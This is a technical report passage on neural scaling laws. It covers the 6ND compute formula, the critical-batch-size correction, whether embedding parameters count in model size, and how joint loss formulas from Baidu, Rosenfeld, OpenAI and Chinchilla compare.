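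According to the latest figure from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing about 10,000-fold in total. Over a few years, doubling every 3.4 months produces far more growth than doubling every 5.2 months. Carey calculated that the original trend would reach 13 million PF-days by 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, or about 6 million PF-days.

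Carey's question about limits is still open, though the nearest limit may now be how long a training run can last. Epoch AI calculates that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, training runs for frontier models will reach that length around 2027.

### Six operations per parameter per token

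To estimate training compute, Amodei and Hernandez had to examine each network separately, sometimes layer by layer. For Transformers, Kaplan and colleagues used a formula that uses only the model size and the number of tokens.

A Transformer keeps nearly all of its N non-embedding parameters in matrices. To process a token, it multiplies the list of numbers representing that token by one matrix after another. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token.

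The backward pass requires two such calculations for each matrix. One gives the effect on the loss of changing each parameter, which is the gradient that training needs. The other gives the effect of changing each of the matrix's inputs, which is needed to continue the calculation into the layer before. Each costs about as much as the forward calculation, so the backward pass comes to 4N and the total to 6N. For one pass over a dataset of D tokens,

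C ≈ 6ND

When a run repeats its data or stops early, the number of tokens it processes replaces D. That number is the batch size B times the number of steps S, so the general form is C ≈ 6NBS.

The six is the same 2 × 3 that appears in OpenAI's 2018 calculation for AlexNet, but the parameter count N now stands in for the number of multiply-and-adds per example. This would not work for image networks, because they apply the same parameters at many places in the picture. The first layer of DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games, has 3,072 parameters and uses each at 400 positions, for 1.23 million multiply-and-adds.

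As an example of the formula, a model might have 48 layers of width 1,600, where the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. In the standard design, the number of parameters in each layer is about 12 times the square of the width. Attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, accounts for four of the 12, and the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, accounts for the other eight.

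N ≈ 12 × 48 × 1,600² ≈ 1.47 × 10^9 parameters

6N ≈ 8.8 × 10^9 operations per token

8.8 × 10^9 × 22.9 × 10^9 tokens ≈ 2.0 × 10^20 operations, or 2.3 PF-days

This is the compute needed for a single pass over OpenAI's dataset. On the 2018 chart, it would fall between Deep Speech 2 and Xception, an image network that took 5 PF-days. A full-length run of nearly six passes would still use less than a hundredth of AlphaGo Zero's total, so the experiments behind the compute law were small even by the standards of 2017.

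The formula omits the compute attention uses to compare each token with the earlier ones, which depends on the length of the text and involves no parameters. The ratio of this compute to the rest is about the context length divided by 12 times the width. For the model above, with a context of 1,024 tokens, that is 5%. For a model only 128 wide it is 67%, so the formula considerably understates the compute of the smallest models. Kaplan and colleagues listed the omission among their caveats, but mainly as a concern for very long contexts. Their compute count also excludes the embeddings, as N does.

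The shortcut is now commonly taught. For example, slides from a 2024 course on MIT OpenCourseWare give it as "compute = 6 x data x params".

### From training runs to a compute curve

Kaplan and colleagues used this formula to plot loss against compute throughout every training run. A small model uses little compute per token, so its loss falls early and then flattens. A larger model needs more compute before its loss falls, but its loss eventually drops below the small model's. They overlaid the curves for many model sizes and took the lowest loss at each level of compute. A power law fitted to these points had an exponent of 0.057. They left out single-layer models because the change from one layer to two made a visible lump in the curve at around 10^−5 PF-days.

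This curve describes what one type of network could achieve on one dataset with a given amount of compute. Amodei and Hernandez had recorded how much compute people chose to use, so adding more systems to their chart could not have shown this relationship.

But the curve understated what each amount of compute could achieve, because the fixed batch size of 2^19 (about 524,000) tokens was too large for much of training.

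### Correcting for the batch size

The correction came from the theory of McCandlish and colleagues. Suppose that a model must reach a certain loss. With enormous batches, it gets there in the smallest possible number of steps, S_min, but processes far more examples than necessary. With tiny batches, it needs only the smallest possible number of examples, E_min, but a huge number of steps. McCandlish and colleagues found that the cases in between follow a simple curve:

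(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

They derived the formula by asking how much a single noisy step can improve the loss, and then averaging over many steps. They knew several of its assumptions were unrealistic. The formula is justified by how well it fitted whole training runs for image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents.

They defined the critical batch size as B_crit = E_min/S_min. The number of examples is the batch size times the number of steps, and substituting E = BS into the curve gives

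S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. With batches a tenth of that size, it takes 11 times the minimum steps but only 1.1 times the minimum examples. Batches ten times the critical size reverse these two multiples.

For a language model, the examples are tokens and each costs 6N operations, so compute rises and falls with E. Dividing out the waste gives Kaplan and colleagues' adjusted measure:

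C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)

C_min is a limit that no practical run would reach, because reaching it would take far too many steps. Training at the critical batch size uses 2 × C_min of compute.

The correction would only move the line sideways if B_crit were constant, but it grows as the model improves. The gradient shrinks as the loss gets closer to its minimum while the noise stays about the same, so it takes a larger batch to average the noise away. In experiments with LSTMs, McCandlish and colleagues had found that the noise depended on the loss a model had reached and hardly at all on its size. Kaplan and colleagues confirmed this with Transformers of two sizes and fitted a formula:

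B_crit ≈ 2 × 10^8 / L^4.8 tokens

This also explains why they didn't train at the critical batch size, which changes during training. The table applies their fit to batches of 2^19 tokens.

| Loss, in nats | Critical batch size, in tokens | Compute used, as a multiple of C_min |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 39,000 | 14 |
| 5 | about 94,000 | 6.6 |
| 4 | about 270,000 | 2.9 |
| 3 | about 1.1 million | 1.5 |
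| 2.5 | about 2.5 million | 1.2 |

A run that had only reached a loss of 6 had used 14 times the compute it needed, while one that had reached 2.5 had used little more than it needed. On a logarithmic axis, the correction therefore moves the high-loss end of the line far to the left and barely moves the low-loss end. The same drop in loss now spans a wider range of compute, so the line is less steep and its exponent falls from 0.057 to 0.050.

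This small difference in the exponent greatly changes extrapolations. With an exponent of 0.057, halving the loss would take about 190,000 times as much compute, rather than a million times.

The third decimal place of the compute exponent is uncertain. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated the exponent from their fits for model size, training steps and critical batch size, and got 0.054 in the main text and 0.052 in an appendix. The two measured lines, one for the unadjusted runs and one for minimum compute, are also inconsistent with each other. With the published constants, they cross at a loss of about 3.3 nats. Below that loss, the supposed minimum compute is greater than the compute of the unadjusted runs, which is impossible by definition. At 2.5 nats it is about twice as great. At least one of the lines must therefore be slightly off for the larger models, where any forecast has to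 start, though the discrepancy in loss is only a few percent. Kaplan and colleagues had little confidence in their formula for the critical batch size outside the range they had measured.

### How the 2018 work led to the 2020 paper

Kaplan and colleagues do not cite *AI and compute*, but there are other signs of a connection. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days, the unit used in its 2018 chart, and counted operations by the same rules. These similarities are weak evidence on their own, since laboratories tend to reuse their own units and the counting rules follow from how networks train.

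The overlap in people is stronger evidence. Amodei co-wrote the chart's analysis, the batch-size paper and the 2020 paper, a project he guided. Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan were the first two names on the batch-size paper and led the 2020 research. Hernandez did not co-write either paper, but he is thanked for discussions in the acknowledgments of both.

The clearest link between Amodei and Hernandez's 2018 chart and the 2020 scaling laws is the batch-size paper by McCandlish and colleagues. They began with the rapid growth in training compute, citing Amodei and Hernandez, and then described parallel computing as both a major help to that growth and a limit on it. Amodei and Hernandez had described this limit as a diminishing return in the years before 2016. McCandlish and colleagues also wrote that their broader aim was to understand how learning scales with compute and data. Thirteen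 months later, Kaplan and colleagues used the paper's batch-size theory for that purpose and cited it throughout, but they took no data from the 2018 chart.

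## Counting model size without the embeddings

Both the law for model size and the formula 6ND depend on which parameters N includes. Kaplan and colleagues left out the two embedding tables, which hold one vector for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and one for each of the 1,024 positions in the text. N counts only the matrices in the layers:

N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

The two tables together add

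(50,257 + 1,024) × width = 51,281 × width

The layers' parameter count grows with depth and with the square of the width, while the embedding tables grow only with the width, so the tables' share of the model shrinks as the model gets larger. Dividing one formula by the other shows that the tables hold more parameters than the rest of the model until the number of layers times the width reaches about 4,300.

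| Layers | Width | N | Embeddings | Embeddings as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 0.39 million | 6.6 million | 94% |
| 12 | 768 | 85 million | 39 million | 32% |
| 6 | 4,288 | 1.32 billion | 220 million | 14% |
| 48 | 1,600 | 1.47 billion | 82 million | 5% |
| 207 | 768 | 1.47 billion | 39 million | 3% |

The 12-layer row is only an illustration, but the other shapes all come from the 2020 paper. Including the embeddings raises the count by a few percent for a model with over a billion parameters, or somewhat more if the model is very wide. In the smallest models, embeddings make up nearly all of the parameters. The smallest in the study had an N of 768, which fits a single layer of width 8, and its embedding tables would have held about 410,000 parameters. From that model to the largest, N grows about two-million-fold, but the total parameter count grows less than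 4,000-fold.

### What Baidu counted

Hestness and colleagues didn't specify whether their model sizes included embeddings, but the sizes of their translation models almost certainly did. Their two fixed-size translation networks had 17 million and 48 million parameters, with 208 and 512 units per layer respectively and a vocabulary of about 36,500 word pieces. An LSTM layer with 208 units has about 350,000 parameters, so a handful of layers accounts for only about 2 million of the 17 million. Two embedding tables of that width, one for each language's vocabulary, would add about 15 million. The same calculation works for the larger network.

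The language models are harder to check, but embeddings had less influence in them. Baidu limited its word models to 10,000 words to save computation, so their embedding table was about a fifth as long as OpenAI's, and the character models needed just 98 rows. In speech recognition, whether to count embeddings hardly matters because the network outputs letters. If Baidu's word-model sizes include the embedding tables, the smallest models look larger than their layers alone would make them, and the curve of best model size against data is somewhat too flat.

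### Why the lines merged

Kaplan and colleagues defended excluding the embeddings with two graphs of loss against model size, covering models of many depths and widths. When they counted the embeddings, models with different numbers of layers fell on separate lines, so depth seemed to matter a great deal. The lines merged into one when they left the embeddings out. The only clear exceptions were models with fewer than two layers and models that were extremely deep for their width.

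Suppose two models each have 10 million non-embedding parameters (N), one with two layers and the other with six. The two-layer model must be about 645 wide, so its embedding tables hold 33 million parameters. The six-layer model is only about 373 wide, and its tables hold 19 million. If both reach the same loss, they fall on the same point when loss is plotted against N. Plotting loss against total parameters separates them, at 43 million and 29 million, and makes the shallow model appear to use its parameters less efficiently.

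Kaplan and colleagues inferred that the embedding table could be smaller without hurting performance, and noted that work on ALBERT, a 2019 language model, had found the same. Their own evidence is indirect because they used the same vocabulary for every model, so the table changed size only when the model's width did.

*Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024) suggests the opposite, at least for large models. It reports experiments on models with 33 million to 3 billion parameters and a range of vocabularies, and concludes that the best vocabulary size grows with the compute budget. It estimates that Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with a vocabulary of 32,000, should have had at least 216,000 entries. The two results are compatible, because an embedding table can have more rows and still be a smaller share of a much larger model. But N does not change when the vocabulary grows, so a law in N alone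 cannot be used to choose a vocabulary size.

### How much shape matters

The lines could merge only because a model's shape has so little effect on the loss at a given N. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by changing one feature of the shape at a time. They could change the number of attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) without changing N. When they added layers or widened the feed-forward part, they narrowed the model to compensate. They used the fitted law for N to correct for any remaining differences in size.

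The loss varied by only a few percent when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40. Among models of about 1.5 billion parameters, depth also made no visible difference to performance on other kinds of text, such as Wikipedia. The result applies to Transformers of different shapes, not to network designs in general. LSTMs matched Transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but did worse on later ones.

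Because the curve is so shallow, a difference of "a few percent" in loss corresponds to a large difference in model size. With an exponent of 0.076, a model whose loss is 3% higher needs about 48% more parameters to catch up. At a loss of 2.3 nats, 3% is 0.07 nats, while Kaplan and colleagues estimated that repeated runs differ by about 0.02. Shape mattered much less than scale over the range they covered, but a difference of that size would still matter to someone paying for a large training run.

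Image researchers had treated shape as something to optimise. EfficientNet, a 2019 family of image networks by Tan and Le, came with a rule for enlarging depth, width and image resolution together. Depth and width each grow exponentially with a single scaling setting φ, but at different rates. If depth grows as a^φ and width as b^φ, then

width ∝ depth^(ln b / ln a)

so width follows a power law in depth. Kaplan and colleagues thought that for language models this exponent should be about 1, meaning that the ratio of width to depth stays fixed, but they considered the exact shape unimportant. They also observed that EfficientNet's accuracy seemed to follow an approximate power law in model size. It is thus a precedent for scaling with model size as well as a contrast on shape.

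Since then, researchers have reopened the question for language models. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, replaced the single term for model size with one for width and one for depth:

loss = c_w / width + c_d / depth + a term for data + irreducible error

For a fixed N, this formula has a best ratio of width to depth, c_w / (2c_d). Fitting the formula to the models from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 scaling study, gives a ratio of about 64. Any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the loss by less than 5% of its reducible part, the part above the irreducible error. Liu and Gore suggest that OpenAI may have found shape unimportant because its models were near the optimum.

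That can explain only part of the 2020 result. The model with 48 layers has a ratio of 33, inside the flat region, but the one with 6 layers has a ratio of about 715, and its loss was still within 3% of the other's. That 3% is measured against the whole loss, including the irreducible error. If the irreducible error were 1.7 nats, roughly Chinchilla's estimate for its own text, the gap would be more than a tenth of the reducible loss. The penalty for an extreme shape may have looked small only because the irreducible error was included.

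Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, disagree more sharply. They conclude from 30 Transformers with 17 million to 7 billion parameters that the best width grows as compute to the power 0.34, and the best depth only as compute to the power 0.12. They report that past a certain depth, extra layers make a model worse. Their main example is a 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters, whose loss was 0.12 nats higher than that of a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion. The difference in size explains little of this gap, since the 2020 law would predict only about 0.01 nats.

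Training methods might explain more of it. According to the survey of earlier work in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026), CompleteP, a method that adjusts a network's settings for its depth, can change how efficient deep models are. A deep model that does badly may therefore have the wrong shape or just the wrong settings. In *Gemstones*, McLeish and colleagues (2025) released more than 4,000 checkpoints (saved states of models during training) from Transformers of many shapes. They found that a scaling law's recommendations can depend heavily on the experiment's design and on which checkpoints are included in the fit.

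Researchers still do not agree on how a model's width and depth should change with its size. Liu and Gore's formula keeps the two in proportion, as Kaplan and colleagues recommended, whereas Fahim and Karim's has width growing much faster than depth. Levine and colleagues, in 2020 work that *Gemstones* summarises, found that in large models the best depth grows only logarithmically with width. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that existing theory cannot show that the common practice of fixing the ratio of width to depth makes the best use of compute.

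### What a cleaner line can justify

If losses lie on one line when plotted against N but on several when plotted against total parameters, N is the better predictor of loss for models with that vocabulary. The embedding parameters that N leaves out still take up memory and have to be trained.

One of the tables also takes a lot of computation. Looking up a token's vector takes almost none, but at the output the network must score all 50,257 possible next tokens, which takes 2 × width × 50,257 operations per token. Kaplan and colleagues listed these operations in their breakdown but left them out of their total. For the model with 48 layers of width 1,600, they would add about 5% to the 2N operations of the forward pass. For the model with 2 layers of width 128, they are 16 times as large as 2N. The left end of the compute axis therefore greatly understates how much computation those runs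 used.

A model can also use more compute without having more parameters. Kaplan and colleagues trained recurrent Transformers, which use the same layers repeatedly, so N doesn't fully measure their compute, even for the parameters it includes. These models did slightly better than ordinary Transformers with the same N, but slightly worse for the same compute.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that OpenAI's count, combined with small models, distorted its advice on dividing a compute budget, and they recommend counting all parameters and all compute. The strongest evidence for leaving embeddings out comes from *Predictable Scale* (2025), which introduced a scaling formula called Farseer. The researchers fitted the formula twice to the same 21 model sizes, once with embeddings and once without. Embeddings made up 40% of the smallest model and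 6% of the largest. Both versions fitted those models well, but the version without embeddings had less than a quarter of the other's error when extrapolated to a model with 25.1 billion parameters. Unlike the 2020 graphs, this test measured prediction directly, but it had only one target size and used a more complicated formula than OpenAI's.

The recommendations serve different purposes, so they conflict less than they seem to. A researcher has good reason to exclude the embeddings when predicting the loss of a much larger model with the same vocabulary, but dividing a fixed budget requires counting everything that uses part of it, including the embeddings.

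Recent papers differ on whether to count embeddings. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) excludes them for more than 30 existing models, which leaves Pythia-14M with just 1.2 million of its roughly 14 million parameters. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) studies networks whose vocabulary tables make up 15% to 67% of all parameters. It reports results under three counts and treats the total as the main one. The intermediate count includes the output table but not the input table, because only the output table is used in a large matrix multiplication.

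Converting published results from one count to the other requires an assumption about the models' shape. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), for example, assumes a ratio of width to depth in order to combine Chinchilla's law, which uses total parameters, with OpenAI's laws for images and video, which exclude embeddings. Often a reader cannot tell which count a study used. In *(MIS)FITTING*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 15 did not explain how they had counted parameters or training compute. When they refitted one public set of models, with 5 million to 901 million parameters, leaving the embeddings out of N changed the resulting law substantially, and the gap widened at larger scales. Leaving them out of the compute made very little difference.

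## One formula for model size and data together

OpenAI's law for N assumes unlimited data, and its law for D assumes a large enough model. In practice, a model has a finite number of parameters and a finite amount of text to learn from, and either may limit its performance. A joint formula gives the loss for any pair of N and D. Baidu's researchers had two separate curves in 2017, and by January 2020 two other groups had each published a joint formula.

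### Baidu's curve for the best model size

Hestness and colleagues also recorded how many parameters the best network they found had at each dataset size D. From theoretical work on model capacity, they expected this number to grow as D^p, with p between 0.5 and 1. If p were 1, twice as much data would call for a model twice as large. All their measured exponents were below 1, so the best model grew more slowly than the data.

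| Models | Exponent p | Data at which a model eight times as large becomes the best size |
|---|---|---|
| Words, two-layer LSTM and highway network | 0.69 | 20 times as much |
| Words, four-layer LSTM | 0.78 | 14 times |
| Characters, stochastic gradient descent | 0.78 | 14 times |
| Characters, Adam | 0.92 | 10 times |
| Images | 0.57 | 38 times |

The last column inverts the exponent, as in 8^(1/0.69), which is about 20. The team tried too few speech model sizes to fit a useful curve. They also worked out an exponent of about 0.72 for two of the learners in Banko and Brill's 2001 study.

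The two rows for characters describe the same network design and text. Changing only the training algorithm moved the exponent from 0.78 to 0.92, and the best models trained with Adam had 8 to 11 times as many parameters as the best models trained with the other algorithm. The exponent therefore depends partly on the training method and is not simply a property of language.

*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* used Baidu's two curves to project that datasets would have to grow 33 to 971 times, and models 6.6 to 456 times, to reach its target error rates. But the curves don't predict the error of a model that is larger or smaller than the best size.

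### The first surface

In September 2019, Jonathan Rosenfeld, a doctoral student at MIT, and his colleagues filled that gap with *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*. They objected that Baidu had needed compute-intensive searches at large scale to find its best models. They wanted to predict a large model's error from small ones without any search. To do this, they fixed a rule for enlarging each network, usually by widening its layers, and kept every training setting constant.

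They used six image datasets and three collections of text: Penn Treebank (0.9 million words of news), WikiText-2 (2 million words of Wikipedia) and WikiText-103 (100 million). They trained LSTMs on the two smaller collections and a Transformer on the largest. For each text collection, they used fractions of the data as small as 1/32 and shrank the network by a factor of four at a time, from 20 or 41 million parameters to 1/4,096 of that size. These parameter counts exclude word embeddings, as OpenAI's later counts did. They tested 42 to 49 combinations of model size and data size for each dataset.

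The same pattern appeared throughout. With the data fixed, a larger model had a lower error, roughly along a power law, until the error levelled off at a height that depended on the amount of data. With the model fixed, more data had the same effect, and the final height depended on the model. In this report's symbols, the simplest formula that does both is a sum:

e(N, D) = a / D^α + b / N^β + c

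The constant c represents the irreducible error. The sum goes wrong for very small models or datasets, where it rises without limit, although a real model that has learned nothing still does about as well as guessing. Rosenfeld and his co-authors therefore put the sum inside a second formula:

error = ε₀ × e / √(e² + η²)

They wrote this in an equivalent form with complex numbers. When e is much larger than η, the fraction is close to 1 and the error stays near the guessing level ε₀. When e is much smaller than η, the error is nearly proportional to e, so it follows the power laws again. They chose this transition for convenience and did not claim it was the true one.

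When they fitted the formula to 90% of the combinations and predicted the rest, the average relative error was below 1% for every dataset, with a standard deviation below 5%. Extrapolation was harder. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million labelled photographs, they fitted only models up to 1/16 of full size, trained on up to 1/8 of the data, and predicted all the larger combinations. The average error was 4.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. On WikiText-103, the average was 0.5% and the standard deviation 1.7%. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in these averages, so the standard deviations better indicate how far off a single prediction might be. Extrapolation worked badly when the small models had barely improved on guessing, because their errors revealed little about the slopes.

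For WikiText-103, Rosenfeld and colleagues found exponents of 0.74 for data and 0.56 for model size, several times larger than OpenAI's. Most of the gap arises because their exponents describe only the error above a floor, which their fit puts at more than 3 nats per word.

### OpenAI's formula and its three principles

Kaplan and colleagues combined their two laws differently:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

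The first term in the brackets grows as the model gets smaller, and the second grows as the dataset gets smaller. Raising their sum to the outer exponent gives the loss. The OpenAI researchers chose this form based on three principles.

The first is that the formula must allow for a change of tokenization, which they expected to multiply every loss by some factor r. Their formula does, because multiplying N_c by r^(1/α_N) and D_c by r^(1/α_D) multiplies the whole expression by r.

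The second principle is that the formula must reduce to the separate laws for N and D at the extremes. With unlimited data, D_c/D vanishes and the two exponents on the first term multiply to α_N, which leaves the law for N. With an infinitely large model, the first term vanishes, leaving the law for D.

Many formulas pass both tests, including the plain sum of the two laws, but the third principle rules that sum out. It requires that, when data are plentiful, the loss can be written as a series in 1/D, 1/D² and so on, so that the extra loss from limited data eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/D. In the plain sum, it would shrink only as D^(−0.095). OpenAI's formula satisfies the principle because D_c/D has no exponent of its own inside the brackets, which is also why the formula treats N and D differently. A symmetrical version would have needed a fifth parameter and would not have had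 the required series.

The reasoning behind the third principle resembles the coin example. A model overfits because it learns accidental features of its sample, and the variance of these features falls as 1/D. Kaplan and colleagues called this principle more speculative than the others because it assumes the limited sample matters more than other sources of variance, such as small batches and imperfect optimization. They would not have been very confident of it without evidence, and they considered the quality of the fit the best argument for their formula.

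### The fit and where it failed

The joint fit gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. The exponent for model size matches the one from the separate law. These constants give the following losses, in nats:

| Parameters, N | 220 million tokens | 2.2 billion tokens | 22 billion tokens | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.49 | 3.32 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
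| 100 million | 3.28 | 2.86 | 2.77 | 2.76 |
| 1 billion | 3.22 | 2.62 | 2.37 | 2.32 |

Increasing model size from 100 million to a billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.40 nats with 22 billion tokens of data, but by only 0.06 nats with 220 million tokens. The smallest model gains almost nothing from data beyond 2.2 billion tokens.

The researchers called the fit excellent except at the smallest dataset, which had about 20 million tokens, 1/1,024 of the full dataset. At their batch size, one pass through it took only 40 updates, and the models began to overfit very early. The researchers suggested that such a small dataset might belong to a different regime and listed the poor fit among their caveats. OpenAI's formula has no upper limit like Rosenfeld's guessing level, but this probably didn't cause the poor fit, because the formula predicts a loss of about 4.1 nats for 20 million tokens,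 far below the 10.8 nats of a model that gives every token the same probability.

### What OpenAI acknowledged about Rosenfeld's work

Kaplan and colleagues cited Rosenfeld's study twice, as if it were two papers. In their survey of related work, they described it as very recent, covering a variety of datasets, with a formula similar to theirs. In a footnote to the same section, they added that another paper with similar predictions had appeared after they completed their own work, but both entries in the reference list have the same authors, title and year.

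If the footnote is accurate, OpenAI's researchers had finished their work by about September 2019 and arrived at their formula independently. In his doctoral thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, Rosenfeld (2021) wrote that OpenAI's results came "following our work", which may simply mean that they came later. He called them very similar to his own, but limited to language and at a much larger scale. OpenAI's largest model was about 36 times the size of his largest language model, and its dataset had about 160 times as many words.

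Later writers divide the credit differently. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) credits Rosenfeld's group with adding model size to Baidu's law for data, and OpenAI with adding compute. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) lists OpenAI's formula as the first joint one, but Rosenfeld's came out four months before OpenAI's. OpenAI contributed a different way of combining the two terms and tested it on much larger language models.

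### How much more data a larger model needs

The 2020 formula leads to a rule about overfitting. Dividing the loss on a limited dataset by the loss the same model would reach with unlimited data gives

L(N, D) / L(N, ∞) = [1 + (N/N_c)^0.74 × D_c/D]^0.103

where 0.74 is α_N/α_D. The penalty depends only on the ratio of N^0.74 to D. Kaplan and colleagues wanted to keep it near 0.02, their estimate of the variation between repeated runs. For the right-hand side to equal 1.02, the second term in the brackets must be about 0.21, which gives

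D ≳ 5,000 × N^0.74

For a model eight times as large, the rule requires 8^0.74 times as much data, or about five times. A model with a million parameters needs about 140 million tokens, or 140 per parameter, and one with a billion needs about 23 billion, or 23 per parameter. The billion-parameter model would need roughly all the text OpenAI had, so the researchers expected their largest models to overfit slightly.

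In their survey of related work, OpenAI's researchers noted that Baidu had found that data must grow faster than model size, whereas they had found that it could grow more slowly. Baidu's exponent of 0.69 for word models does imply that a model eight times as large needs 20 times as much data, which is four times what OpenAI's rule requires.

But the two groups were measuring different things. Baidu's team looked for the model size with the lowest error on each dataset. With most regularization removed, including dropout (switching off random units during training) in the word models, a model that was too large could do worse than a smaller one. OpenAI's researchers used 10% dropout, stopped each run when the test loss ceased to fall, and expected larger models always to do better. Reading down any column of the table above, the loss keeps falling, so their formula has no best model size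 for a given dataset. Their rule gives the amount of data beyond which a particular model would gain very little from more. (How to divide a fixed compute budget is a third question, with another answer.)

Early stopping may explain less of the difference than dropout does. In at least some of its translation experiments, Baidu also scored each run at its lowest validation error, which has much the same effect as stopping training at that point.

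The two results are still connected, because they cannot both hold indefinitely for models trained the same way. Suppose one such model is larger than the best size for its dataset. By definition, it does no better than the best-sized model, even though its extra parameters would lower its loss if data were unlimited. If its overfitting penalty is under 2%, those parameters can lower the unlimited-data loss by at most 2%. By OpenAI's law for N, the model is then no more than about 30% larger than the best size. But the largest model that OpenAI's rule allows grows as D^1.35, while Baidu's best size grows as D^0.69, so with enough data the first would exceed the second by far more than 30%. Either the difference in training matters a great deal, or at least one exponent fails outside the range where it was measured.

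There are reasons to distrust both exponents. Baidu had difficulty training its largest models. If that led it to select best models that were too small, its value of p would be too low and the implied need for data too high. Counting embeddings in the size of the word models would have the same effect. But it can't explain the character results, where the vocabulary was tiny and a model eight times as large still needed 10 to 14 times as much data.

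OpenAI's 0.74 is the ratio of two small fitted exponents. The exponents from the separate laws would give 0.80, but for an eightfold larger model this raises the data needed only from 4.7 to 5.3 times as much. Regularization is a larger source of uncertainty, because the researchers did not adjust dropout as they varied model size and data, and they warned that better regularization could change their results.

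The ratio β/α in Rosenfeld's formula can be compared with OpenAI's, although the individual exponents can't. It has a similar meaning because letting D grow as N^(β/α) keeps the two terms in proportion. For WikiText-103 the ratio is 0.76, so a model eight times as large can use about five times as much data, almost exactly OpenAI's figure. The ratio is below 1 for eight of the nine datasets, but it is only 0.42 for Penn Treebank and 0.22 for WikiText-2, so the close match on WikiText-103 is partly luck. On one image dataset, Rosenfeld and colleagues also saw the error rise again in the largest models and confirmed that this was overfitting, so there can be a best model size even with ordinary regularization.

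Some of Baidu's speech results address OpenAI's question more directly than its curve of best model sizes does. Two small speech models stopped improving at about 170 and 860 hours of data. The larger model had only 3.5 times as many parameters but could use about five times as much data, so the useful amount of data grew faster than the model. This is weak evidence because it rests on two approximate points from a different task, but a difference in definitions can't explain why it disagrees with OpenAI's rule.

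Chinchilla's formula, which is also a sum, implies that model size and data should grow at closer to equal rates. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) quotes Chinchilla's published exponents as 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, a ratio of about 1.2. A refit in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) implies a ratio of about 0.95. With these ratios, a model eight times larger would need between 7 and 12 times as much data. However, D in Chinchilla's formula is not a small dataset that the model reads repeatedly until it overfits.

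The best model size and the overfitting threshold need not grow at the same rate, which resolves most of the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues pointed out. It is still unclear whether a larger model generally needs less than a proportional increase in data. OpenAI's rule describes its own training method over the range it tested, and the other evidence is too mixed to show that the rule holds generally.

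### Adding the terms or coupling them

Chinchilla's formula is Rosenfeld's sum, including the floor but without the correction for guessing. It became the standard form, while OpenAI's fell out of common use. The two formulas differ in how model size and data interact. In Chinchilla's sum, a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same number of nats for every model, whereas in OpenAI's formula it lowers the loss more for larger models. In the table above, going from 2.2 to 22 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.02 nats for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.25 for the largest.

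To tell these forms apart, researchers have to vary model size and data independently, as both Rosenfeld's group and OpenAI did. Many later studies trained every model on the same number of tokens per parameter. The model-size and data terms then rise and fall together, so a fit can hardly separate them. Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small models to measure the effect. Across four formulas, including OpenAI's and Chinchilla's, fits to models that varied this ratio predicted unseen models better than fixed-ratio fits in 97.3% of comparisons.

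The sum does not describe even Chinchilla's own data especially well. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that two general-purpose methods, a small neural network and kernel regression, fitted Chinchilla's 245 runs better than the sum did. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) uses 117 runs of code models to compare the sum with Farseer, a formula whose data exponent changes with model size. Farseer's average error was 0.82%, against 1.03% for the sum. Despite their similar errors, the two formulas differ greatly because the sum has a floor of about 0.22 and Farseer has none.

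Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested the interaction directly. These researchers at Meta used 404 existing runs to estimate how the benefit of extra data changes with model size. A sum requires no change at all, but they found one across the whole grid, mostly in the direction OpenAI's formula predicts. They then proposed a compromise:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

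With k = 1, this is Chinchilla's formula. Any other value couples the two terms, as OpenAI's outer exponent does. The Meta researchers compared the two formulas on the existing runs and 134 new ones of their own. On three large runs beyond their own grid, the new formula cut the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the seven largest existing runs, it cut the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

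These results support OpenAI's decision to couple model size and data, but not the rest of its formula. Videau and colleagues kept a floor, let the two inner exponents vary freely, and did not include the 2020 formula in their comparison. The third principle would require β to equal 1, so with plentiful data the benefit of each additional token would fall as 1/D². Across the 404 runs, the benefit fell on average as about 1/D^1.3. Some of those runs were short of data, where the principle allows a slower decline, so the average is evidence against the principle but does not refute it.

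## How to divide a compute budget between model size and data

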